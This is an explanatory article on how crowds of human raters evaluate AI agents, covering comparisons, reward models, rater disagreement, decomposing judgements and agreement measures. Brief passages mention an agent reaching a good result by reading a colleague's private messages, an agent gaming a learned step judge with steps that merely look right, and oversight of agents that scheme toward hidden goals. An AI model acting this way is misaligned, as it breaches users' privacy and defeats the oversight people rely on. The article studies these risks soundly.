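# Crowd evaluation of AI agents: dividing the judgement of behaviour among many people

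## What it means to have a crowd judge an agent

Crowd evaluation of AI agents means having many people each judge part of an agent's behaviour and combining their judgements into a score, a ranking or a signal for further training. Developers use it when an agent produces more work than one person can check, or when nobody can write down in advance what good work looks like.

A hypothetical agent books 10,000 business trips a day. For each one, it searches for flights, reads the company's travel policy, perhaps asks the employee a question, and pays. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced annotators spent about 20 minutes on each record of a customer-support agent at work, and about 30 on each record of a data-analysis agent. At 20 minutes each, checking one day of bookings would take some 3,300 hours, or more than 400 people working eight-hour days. The reviewers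 in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), who looked for invented facts in the work of industrial agents, needed only 8 to 12 minutes per record, but at that pace the bookings would still take roughly 170 to 250 people to check. Both estimates are probably too low, because in both projects a model had already marked the suspected errors.

### Trajectories, labels and rewards

In this field, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in some environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a computer. At each step it receives an observation, such as a page of flight results, and chooses an action, such as opening the 9:40 departure. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. Pisupati and colleagues store each trajectory as an ordered list of messages containing what the user wrote, what the agent wrote, the commands it sent to other software and what that software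 returned. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips of one to two seconds from video games and simulated robots. For the travel agent, a clip might be the few steps in which it chooses a hotel.

A rater is anyone whose judgement of an agent's behaviour is recorded, and a label is one rater's judgement of one item. "This booking is fine" is a label, and so is "the first itinerary is better than the second", which researchers call a comparison.

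A reward is a number that scores what the agent did, higher for better, and reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to increase that number. The agent attempts the task many times, the training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely, and the agent tries again. The aim is to increase the total reward over the whole trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted a little, so the agent can learn to accept a lower reward now (for a question that irritates the traveller) in return for a larger one later (for finding the right hotel). Training this way doesn't ensure that the reward measures what people want. If the reward is money saved, the agent will learn to book a 5 a.m. flight with two connections when that is cheapest, even if the traveller would rather pay more for a better one.

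### Why ask people

Subtracting points for early departures, connections and distance from the office would improve the formula, but it would need another term when a traveller needed the last flight home for a child's birthday.

Christiano and colleagues give more everyday examples, such as a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensors. They use human judgement instead, because people can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they could not specify or demonstrate it. They had no formula for a backflip, but they trained a simulated robot to do one using about an hour of human comparisons of its behaviour.

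A kitchen experiment in Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, allows a more direct test, because the researchers did write a reward formula. A simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. The formula had a separate case for each stage, adding up the arm's distance from the handle and how far the door still had to move. The robot learned better from volunteers' judgements than from judgements computed with the formula. The researchers suggest that the volunteers supplied information the formula lacked. This is only one task, and a better formula might have closed the gap, but someone would have had to devise it, and Pulkit Agrawal, one of the researchers, describes reward design as among the most time-consuming parts of building a robotic agent (MIT News, *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train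 robots*).

Asking people to judge every action would cost far too much, since training can take thousands of hours of the agent's experience. Developers therefore usually collect a limited number of labels and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores the behaviour no human has judged.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose the travel company can pay for 3,000 labels a day. It could send 3,000 different bookings to one rater each. This gives coverage, a broad view of the day's work, though 7,000 bookings would still go unread. Or it could send 600 bookings to five raters each. This gives redundancy, which makes the verdict on each booking firmer and gives some idea of how far people agree about it. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant by serving 1,000 meals, either to 1,000 diners who each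 try one or to 20 diners who all try the same 50.

Having several people judge the same trajectory shows how often they disagree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students watched each trajectory of an agent operating a phone and marked it a success or a failure. Pairs of raters agreed 88.4% of the time on average. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), raters had the harder task of identifying the step where a failed trajectory first went wrong. Pairs of raters named the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. The two agreement rates are not directly comparable, since random guesses would match about half the time on success or failure but hardly ever on one step in a long record. Still, with one rater per trajectory, a project would have recorded a single root cause each time, with no way to tell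 how often a second rater would have chosen a different one.

The remaining option is decomposition, which gives parts of one judgement to different raters. For a flight booking, one person checks the dates against the request, another checks the fare against company policy, and a third reads the agent's messages for tone. Each check takes less time and knowledge than judging the whole booking. The risk is that raters miss a fault that none of them was assigned to check, such as a flight that lands an hour after the meeting starts, even though the dates, fare and tone are all fine.

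Projects mix these approaches. In *Counsel*, 15 trajectories went to all three annotators and the rest to one each. The project also split the judgement between a model, which flagged steps that looked wrong, and the annotators, who marked each flag as sound, as right about the place but wrong about the reason, or as a false alarm. This made the human part manageable, but the annotators did not search for unflagged errors.

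### Three kinds of crowd

Paid annotators follow instructions, and whoever pays them can test them and discard bad work. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences about each task and had them compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, at three to five seconds a pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, recruited raters at 14 dollars an hour through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

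Volunteers cost less than paid workers, but they have less obligation to do the work. The kitchen robot's crowd was 109 unpaid people in 13 countries, who supplied 2,678 labels. Torne and colleagues asked each of them for 30 labels, a job of under two minutes, and let them stop whenever they liked. A question has to be very simple for volunteers to answer it on those terms. The team had recruited its own acquaintances, and nearly half of them were between 18 and 24, so the group did not represent the world's population despite the number of countries.

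Live users are people using the agent for their own purposes, whose reactions the developer records as judgements. For example, a traveller who cancels the hotel the agent booked and books another has judged the agent's choice without filling in a form. Live users know what they wanted, which an outside annotator has to guess, but they are untrained and have not agreed to judge carefully. Visitors to Arena, a public website where people put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer, are also live users. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) draws on 33,000 of these conversations.

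The distinction between paid raters and live users can blur. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were paid, but they judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had some of the knowledge a live user would have.

### From comparisons to scores

A pile of comparisons is not yet a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each option a score and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one to the other. If itinerary A has score a and itinerary B has score b, then:

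P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Let A score 1.0 and B score 0.0. Then e^1.0 is 2.718 and e^0.0 is 1, so the chance that a rater prefers A is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. Scores of 6.0 and 5.0 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2.0 gives 88%, and a difference of 3.0 gives 95%.

In practice, the developer starts with the votes and looks for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0. Chess ratings use the same idea, with game results in place of votes. For clips, Christiano and colleagues score every step, add up the scores in each clip, and compare the totals.

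They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people misclick and lose concentration even when the answer is obvious. The plain formula ignores this and makes the better option practically certain to win if the difference is large enough. The correction lowers A's chance of winning in the worked example from 73% to 71%, and caps any option's chance at 95%.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

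The 73% could mean that every rater leans towards A and would pick it about three times in four, or that 73 people in 100 always want A and the other 27 always want B. The first reading reflects raters' mistakes and the second reflects differences in what they want, and any method of combining labels has to deal with both.

Raters often make mistakes. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, cite an earlier study in which people comparing an agent's behaviours had error rates from 12% to 37%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their old answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. *RLHF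 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured each rater's inconsistency in a dataset called PluriHarms and found a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad raters to remove, so a few careless people don't account for most of the inconsistency.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow from survey research to divide a rater's error into three parts. The first comes from the item, such as a confusing itinerary that misleads everybody. The second comes from lasting traits of the rater, such as not knowing the company's policy on taxis. The third is temporary, such as misreading a date late in the afternoon. All three assume that there is a correct answer, so the framework has a second version for matters of taste or value, in which each rater has their own true answer.

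Differences in taste seem to explain much of the disagreement among annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of chatbot answers in which several annotators had compared each pair. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. They attribute more than three quarters of these disagreements at least partly to matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. However, they based this on their own reading of samples, and may have counted some annotators' mistakes as differences in taste.

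*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that votes alone cannot establish what disagreement among raters means. Suppose 100 raters must each choose between an early direct flight and a later one with a connection, and the vote splits 50–50. At least three different kinds of crowd would produce that result.

| The crowd | One forced vote | Same raters asked twice | "No preference" allowed |
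|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50–50 | Half repeat their answer | Nobody uses it |
| Two settled camps | 50–50 | All repeat their answer | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | Half repeat their answer | Everybody uses it |

Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. A 73–27 result could come from raters who each choose A 73% of the time, from 73 firm supporters and 27 firm opponents, or from 46 firm supporters and 54 people with no view who guess and split evenly. Recruiting more raters would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

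Wavering calls for collecting more labels and averaging them. Settled camps call for a decision about whom to serve, or for different bookings for different travellers. Indifference may mean that the question needs rewriting. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to collect something besides the votes, and the table shows what each addition can distinguish. Repeating questions identifies the camps but doesn't separate wavering from indifference, while a "no preference" button identifies only the indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues also measure how lasting the disagreement is, by taking the rate at which two different raters disagree and subtracting the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. The result is 50% for two equal camps (50% minus zero) and zero for a crowd of waverers (50% minus 50%).

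Some projects now include repeated questions. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose which actions they would like a robot to take in 1,800 scenes, and showed each person 20 of the scenes twice without telling them. Hiding the repeats matters because the proof depends on the second answer being independent of the first, and a rater who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

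Even a perfect repeat test cannot fully separate taste from error, because it only distinguishes lasting disagreement from passing disagreement, and a rater who does not know the taxi policy will give the same wrong answer every time. Asking raters for their reasons helps. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a project on whether one sentence follows from another, had annotators explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations held up, so that a label its own author would no longer defend could count as an error. A rater who rejects the early flight because "it arrives on Wednesday", when it arrives on Tuesday, has made a mistake, while one who writes "I'd rather sleep" is stating a preference.

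## Dividing the judgement among raters

Before collecting labels, a developer has to decide what each rater will see and what question they will answer. These decisions determine which faults a rater can notice and, largely, how much each label costs.

### What to show

A rater who sees the whole trajectory can notice almost any fault, such as the travel agent searching only one airline or asking the employee the same question twice. But whole trajectories are slow to judge, as the annotators for *Counsel* found. And if the rater gives only a single verdict of "bad" on a 60-step booking, the developer can't tell which step went wrong.

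Short clips take only seconds to judge, so the same budget covers far more of the agent's behaviour. But raters don't see what happened before or after the clip. For example, an agent that chooses the most expensive hotel looks wasteful to a rater who didn't see that the cheaper ones were full.

Judging single steps shows where the work went wrong, but it takes extra time because the rater usually has to read the earlier steps to know whether the one being judged makes sense. Many steps also have no clear verdict. Opening a third airline's website might be thorough or a waste of time, depending on what the agent finds there.

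A rater who judges only the final product (here the itinerary and the receipt) doesn't have to read the record, and sometimes a program can do the checking. But the product doesn't show how the agent got there. The agent might have found the right hotel by reading a colleague's private messages. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, note that models trained only on final answers regularly reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A final product can also take a long time to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book before they could judge a summary of it.

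### What to ask

| Question | Cost to the rater | What the answer gives | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | Looking at two items | An order between them | How much better, and whether either is any good |
| How good is this, from 1 to 5? | Looking at one item and keeping a steady scale | A level of quality | Differences between items with the same rating |
| Approve or reject? | Looking at one item | A pass rate for the agent | Why an item failed, and by how much |
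| Did the agent break this rule? | Looking at one item and learning the rule | The kind of fault | Every fault outside the rule |

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested ratings against comparisons. Twenty people unfamiliar with the simulated robots each spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For a running robot called Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because people had to choose between runs that looked nearly the same. However, each comparison covered two clips, so people got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (about 14).

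The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. This is weak evidence for ratings, because only six or seven people worked on each robot and because the advantage was most consistent when the researchers kept only the three best participants. Participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating, but they were evenly split on which method they preferred.

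A good-or-bad rating carries at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison without ties. Finer scales can carry more, up to a point. One of the researchers rated Cheetah clips on scales with two to eight grades, and the robot learned better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people can attach a meaning to "very bad" or "ok" but struggle when there are too many grades. A tired rater's standards may also drift, and if nearly every clip gets the same grade, the reward model has little to learn from. The researchers propose starting with ratings to find roughly what is good, then refining with comparisons.

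Another option is to supplement the comparison. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had raters pick the best of several chatbot replies, but also let them mark all the replies as poor. This shows whether even the best reply was poor, which is the most important information that a plain comparison leaves out.

### Splitting a book into two hundred parts

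Between 2021 and 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind tried three ways of breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI divided the material itself in their book project.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (fragments of words), or a page or two, and a language model summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. These two steps were repeated until one summary of the whole book remained, usually after three rounds of joining. Raters worked on one point in this tree of summaries at a time. They either wrote their own summary of the text at that point or compared two of the model's summaries, judging them only against that text. Higher up the tree, the text was itself a string of summaries, so raters didn't need to read the book.

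A rater spent about 2.5 minutes reading a passage and 1.5 minutes on each comparison, and usually made three comparisons per reading. Reading the whole book would have taken 12 hours, and writing a summary another hour. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time spent on 100,000 labels would have been enough for summaries of at most 2,000 books.

To test the result, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and scored the model's out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and over 15% scored five. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's average was well below the human average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president.

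The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single point in the tree, partly because raters judged higher-level summaries against the summaries below them, not the original text. If the summary of a passage confuses two characters, a rater one level up can't tell, and will prefer a summary that repeats the mistake. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model read a request for the heroine's hand as a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original text, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have made the raters' job harder.

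Summarising a book chapter by chapter can lose information even when no one makes a mistake. If a novel builds up resentment between two people through small details, each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the theme never reaches the final one. Models can now take in a whole novel at once and no longer need the tree of summaries, but a person who wants to check a model's summary still needs the 12 hours to read the book.

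### Asking about one rule at a time

Glaese and colleagues, at DeepMind, instead divided the standard of judgement into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". The rules applied to Sparrow, their chatbot, which answered factual questions with the help of web searches. A paid participant saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. Other raters picked the best reply in ordinary conversations. The researchers trained one reward model to estimate the chance that a dialogue broke a given rule, and another to predict which reply people would prefer. They then used both models' scores as rewards in training Sparrow. Afterwards, participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

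To find out whether separate rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues with an earlier chatbot. In about half, participants tried to make it break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break one general rule against harmful statements. Other raters judged the dialogues against both kinds of rule, with two people for each rule. Agreement was clearly higher with specific rules, though raters still disagreed often. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.37 for whether the chatbot had broken the general rule. It was 0.53 when the answers about specific rules were combined into a single verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of them.

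The specific answers also made better training data. Given one dialogue in which the chatbot broke a rule and one in which it didn't, a model trained on the answers about separate rules gave the rule-breaking dialogue the higher risk score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

Each extra rule adds work for the raters. To avoid tiring them, the researchers usually asked each rater about only one rule per dialogue, and never more than five. Even at five rules per reading, getting two verdicts on all 23 rules would take at least ten readings. A list of rules also has gaps. Among 566 dialogues aimed at the general rule, at least 19 revealed a harm that none of the specific rules covered, which is a good reason to keep one broad question alongside the narrow ones. But people given only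 the broad question seldom asked for financial advice, even though their instructions listed it.

Later in 2022, researchers at Anthropic extended the use of written rules with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model replaces human raters in judging harmfulness by comparing answers against a list of principles.

### Marking each step of a solution

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had raters judge a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems one step at a time. The raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were misleading or unhelpful but technically valid. The training data contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

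The researchers used labels only up to the first wrong step. This kept the raters' work close to that of judging the solution as a whole, because a rater without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway, and marking where it occurs takes almost no extra work.

They trained one reward model on these step labels and another on whether the final answer was right. For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions and a reward model chose one. On 500 competition problems, the step-trained model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time. On newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

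The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison couldn't show that the step labels were responsible. The researchers therefore repeated the test with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human raters. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final performance on school mathematics, so the benefit may depend on how hard the problems are.

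In 2023 Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate step labels, but other researchers soon found ways to do it. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes one approach, in which a model finishes the solution many times from the step in question, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score measures how often a step leads to success, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that researchers have extended step scores to agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was right and they have to estimate this from how the task turns out. For the travel agent, repeated attempts would mean trying to finish the same partial booking 16 times, presumably on a simulated airline website. Other projects use formal verification tools,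 which check reasoning mechanically, to train models that judge steps.

The automated judges have their own problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that reward models trained on individual steps typically do badly on mathematics harder than the standard training sets, and worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that an agent can game any learned judge of steps by learning to produce steps that merely look right.

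### Ruling out one answer

All these methods need someone who can judge each part correctly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out a heart problem.

Suppose a booking fails and the travel agent names one of four parts of the system as the cause: the payment system, the airline connection, the calendar or the policy database. Each part has an engineer who can tell whether the fault is there, but no engineer understands the whole system. For every failed booking, the company picks one of the four engineers at random and asks, "Is it yours?" A "yes" identifies the cause, while a "no" only rules out one option. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate the agent's accuracy from the "no" answers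 alone.

Let K be the number of options, A the agent's unknown accuracy, and r the share of "no" cases in which the agent chose the very option that the engineer ruled out. When the agent is right, it can't have chosen the excluded option, because that option is wrong. When the agent is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The excluded option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

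r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If engineers rule out one option for each of 300 failed bookings, and the agent had named that option in 30 of them, then r is 10%. With K = 4, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%, even though nobody has identified the true cause of any failure.

Exclusions give a less precise estimate than full answers because the formula multiplies any sampling error in r by K − 1. With 300 exclusions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 full answers. To match the precision of one full answer, the company needs 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions, which is about 3.9 here. This number rises quickly with more options or a weaker agent, reaching 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

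The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- Each question has a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is right, and there is an expert for each option.
- The choice of expert is random. If engineers instead ruled out the most tempting wrong option, and the agent's wrong answers matched it half the time, r would be 15% and the estimate would fall to 55%.
- A "no" is reliable. If 5% of the exclusions ruled out the correct option by mistake, and the agent was as accurate on those cases as on the rest, r would rise to 13% and the estimate would drop to 61%.

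A small error rate among experts can therefore distort the estimate more than sampling error does. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling biased and noisy exclusions but do not use them in their estimate.

The method was tested on a model that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and medical abstracts into disease categories. The table gives the estimated accuracy in per cent, with the average standard deviation within a run. The combined estimate is an average weighted towards the more precise source.

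| Data | Full answers only | Exclusions only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (496) | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| Financial reports (3,269) | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

For the financial reports, the exclusions alone were about half as precise as the full answers, despite being 15 times as numerous, as the formula predicts. Adding them to the full answers still helped a little. But the researchers generated every "no" from the answer keys rather than asking analysts or doctors, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real specialists would misjudge where their own fields end.

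Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to improve agents, without retraining a model. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, generated different workflows (sequences of instructions and model calls) and used the exclusion-based score to search for better ones. The resulting agents beat hand-designed workflows on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts.

The researchers ran each search with both the corrected accuracy and the raw rate of avoiding the excluded option, then reported whichever did better, which inflates the results somewhat. With ADAS, using the corrected score raised accuracy on medical abstracts from 61.6% to 67.8% but lowered it on the science questions from 47.2% to 42.4%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise in the corrected score. But the correction only stretches the scale, so it can't change which workflow ranks highest on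 a given set of labels. The differences may come from how the programs respond to the size of a score, or from chance.

### When every part looks fine

Suppose the travel company requires a manager's approval for any trip over $2,000. The agent pays $900 for flights, $800 for a hotel and $700 for a car. Three raters each see one of these payments and judge it acceptable because it is under the limit. Nobody notices that the whole trip cost $2,400 and that no manager approved it. A rater who saw the whole trajectory could add up the payments. So could a rater whose only job was to check the total, but someone would have to think of that job in advance.

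Some harms don't show up even in a whole trajectory, and someone has to look at many answers together to catch them. Glaese and colleagues point out that a chatbot could obey their rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention women when people ask about notable scientists. They looked for such patterns with sets of test questions, scoring the answers from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). On ambiguous questions in one of these sets, reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average score from 0.05 to 0.10, and the score rose in 10 of 11 categories. The increase is small, but it came from the same training that made Sparrow better at following most of its rules.

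Raters can also undo one another's work. Many of the people choosing Sparrow's best replies had never done the rule-checking task, so they may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke a rule. Glaese and colleagues suspect this is one reason Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those on medical advice and insults.

Small errors add up too. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If each step of a 20-step booking independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole booking has only a 67% chance. A developer who reports the average verdict on steps will therefore greatly overstate how often the agent gets a whole booking right.

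Correlated errors cause a different problem, which matters most for open-ended work such as research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. People would then combine the findings to estimate the chance that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Proposals for supervising such work often rely on dividing it into parts that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some parts will still be hard to judge. For example, experts could reasonably disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new agent.

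They also argue that no existing method properly handles parts whose errors are connected. Suppose three findings suggest that an agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%. If all three findings depend on the same assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Raters who check the findings one by one may judge each correctly and still leave the developer far too confident.

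This argument concerns what nobody has yet shown, and the paper contains no experiment in which decomposition fails. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far that holds for safety research. They suggest testing methods of dividing the work on tasks that only experts can judge, to see whether the methods bring non-experts closer to the experts' verdict.

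## Choosing the raters, the behaviours and the number of labels

Once the question is settled, the developer has to find people to answer it, choose which of the agent's behaviours to show them, and decide how many people should judge each one.

### Setting up the crowd

Raters often don't need to be experts. A 2008 study by Snow and colleagues found that the combined judgements of non-experts could match those of experts, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) links the wide adoption of crowdsourcing in language research to that study.

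*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) recruited about 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45 from many professions, none with experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers judged more than 15 million steps of behaviour in 30 tasks involving simulated robots, self-driving cars and video games. They made only about 62,000 judgements, each on a pair of clips, because each clip contained 40 to 200 steps.

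The instructions covered many cases on which raters might otherwise have disagreed. Raters were to prefer the walking robot that got further, unless it was about to fall and the other was walking normally. For cars turning left at a junction, raters first checked which car finished and which crashed, then compared average speeds, and could call a tie if these differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Each task came with five examples that the researchers had judged and explained. They also asked people rating video games to play the game for at least ten minutes first.

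Rules like these make raters more consistent but leave them less to judge. A program could apply most of the driving rules, and a developer who writes rules this complete has nearly written the reward formula that the crowd was supposed to replace.

Some developers then set a qualifying test. OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained to follow instructions, partly by measuring how often applicants agreed with its own researchers. The travel company could test applicants on 20 old bookings whose faults it already knows.

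People who pass a test may still stop paying attention later, so developers also hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. A few such questions catch most guessers but miss many mediocre raters. If the company hides ten approve-or-reject questions and requires eight right answers, it will remove about 95% of people who guess. It will also remove 7% of raters who are right 90% of the time, and keep 38% of those who are right only 70% of the time. The hidden questions should be matters of fact, such as whether the dates match the request. If they include a choice between an early direct flight and a later connection, the company will remove people for their preferences.

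Yuan and colleagues checked labels as they came in and revised the task descriptions when they saw common problems. This is sensible because a mistake that many raters share probably comes from the instructions.

To measure the effect of these steps, they had experts label 300 clips of the left-turn task and compared the crowd's labels with the experts'. Five crowd workers labelled 100 clips each under three conditions: with the task description alone, with the five worked examples added, and with the known-answer filter as well. Agreement rose at each stage, to 98% in the last. Part of the last rise is automatic, since the filter discards work that disagrees with the experts. The rules for this task were also unusually explicit, so we can't infer from the 98% how well a crowd would judge whether the travel agent's messages are polite.

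The labels were good enough to train on. Across three driving tasks, agents trained on them succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 70% for agents trained on an eight-part reward formula that the researchers had revised repeatedly. The agents trained on the crowd's labels did much better on left turns (70% against 53%) and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. For walking, jumping and running robots, the most consistent training algorithm scored 73 on average with the crowd's labels and 82 with the original reward formulas.

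### What a small budget buys

A 2026 contest for AI agents that make teaching videos used a much smaller crowd. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59 raters from Prolific compared the ten best agents in 246 head-to-head votes. Raters needed a high-school education and fluent English. In each session, they saw the same two agents teach four topics and chose the video that would better help a particular learner.

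That question has no answer key, so the organisers checked raters' attention instead. Raters had to spend at least 15 seconds on the criteria, play both videos in full and write a reason for each vote, and each session ended with a comprehension check. These checks make careless voting slower, but they can't show whether a careful rater is a good judge of teaching.

The raters earned about £7 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which works out at roughly £2 per comparison. There were too few votes to settle every place in the ranking. Only three agents could advance, and the agents in third and fourth place had each won four of their comparisons with each other, so the organisers had to use further tie-break rules.

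Pay affects the labels as well as the budget. Raters paid per label earn more by working faster, an incentive that hourly pay removes. Raters also have reason to skim the instructions if they aren't paid for the time it takes to read them. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, US data workers describe low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards for evaluating their work.

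### Measuring agreement

When no answer key exists, developers often check how far raters agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 bookings:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

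They agree on 90 bookings. But if each had approved 90% at random, they would both have approved 81% and both rejected 1%, for 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each rater had approved half the bookings and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Kappa can't be calculated when all raters give every item the same answer, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. This happened in *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), where human reviewers and a model grader marked every sampled task in the Chrome browser as a failure.

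Early work on training language models from comparisons reported raw agreement. In OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. For InstructGPT, the training-data labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group of labellers did so about 77% of the time. With two options and chance agreement of 50%, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

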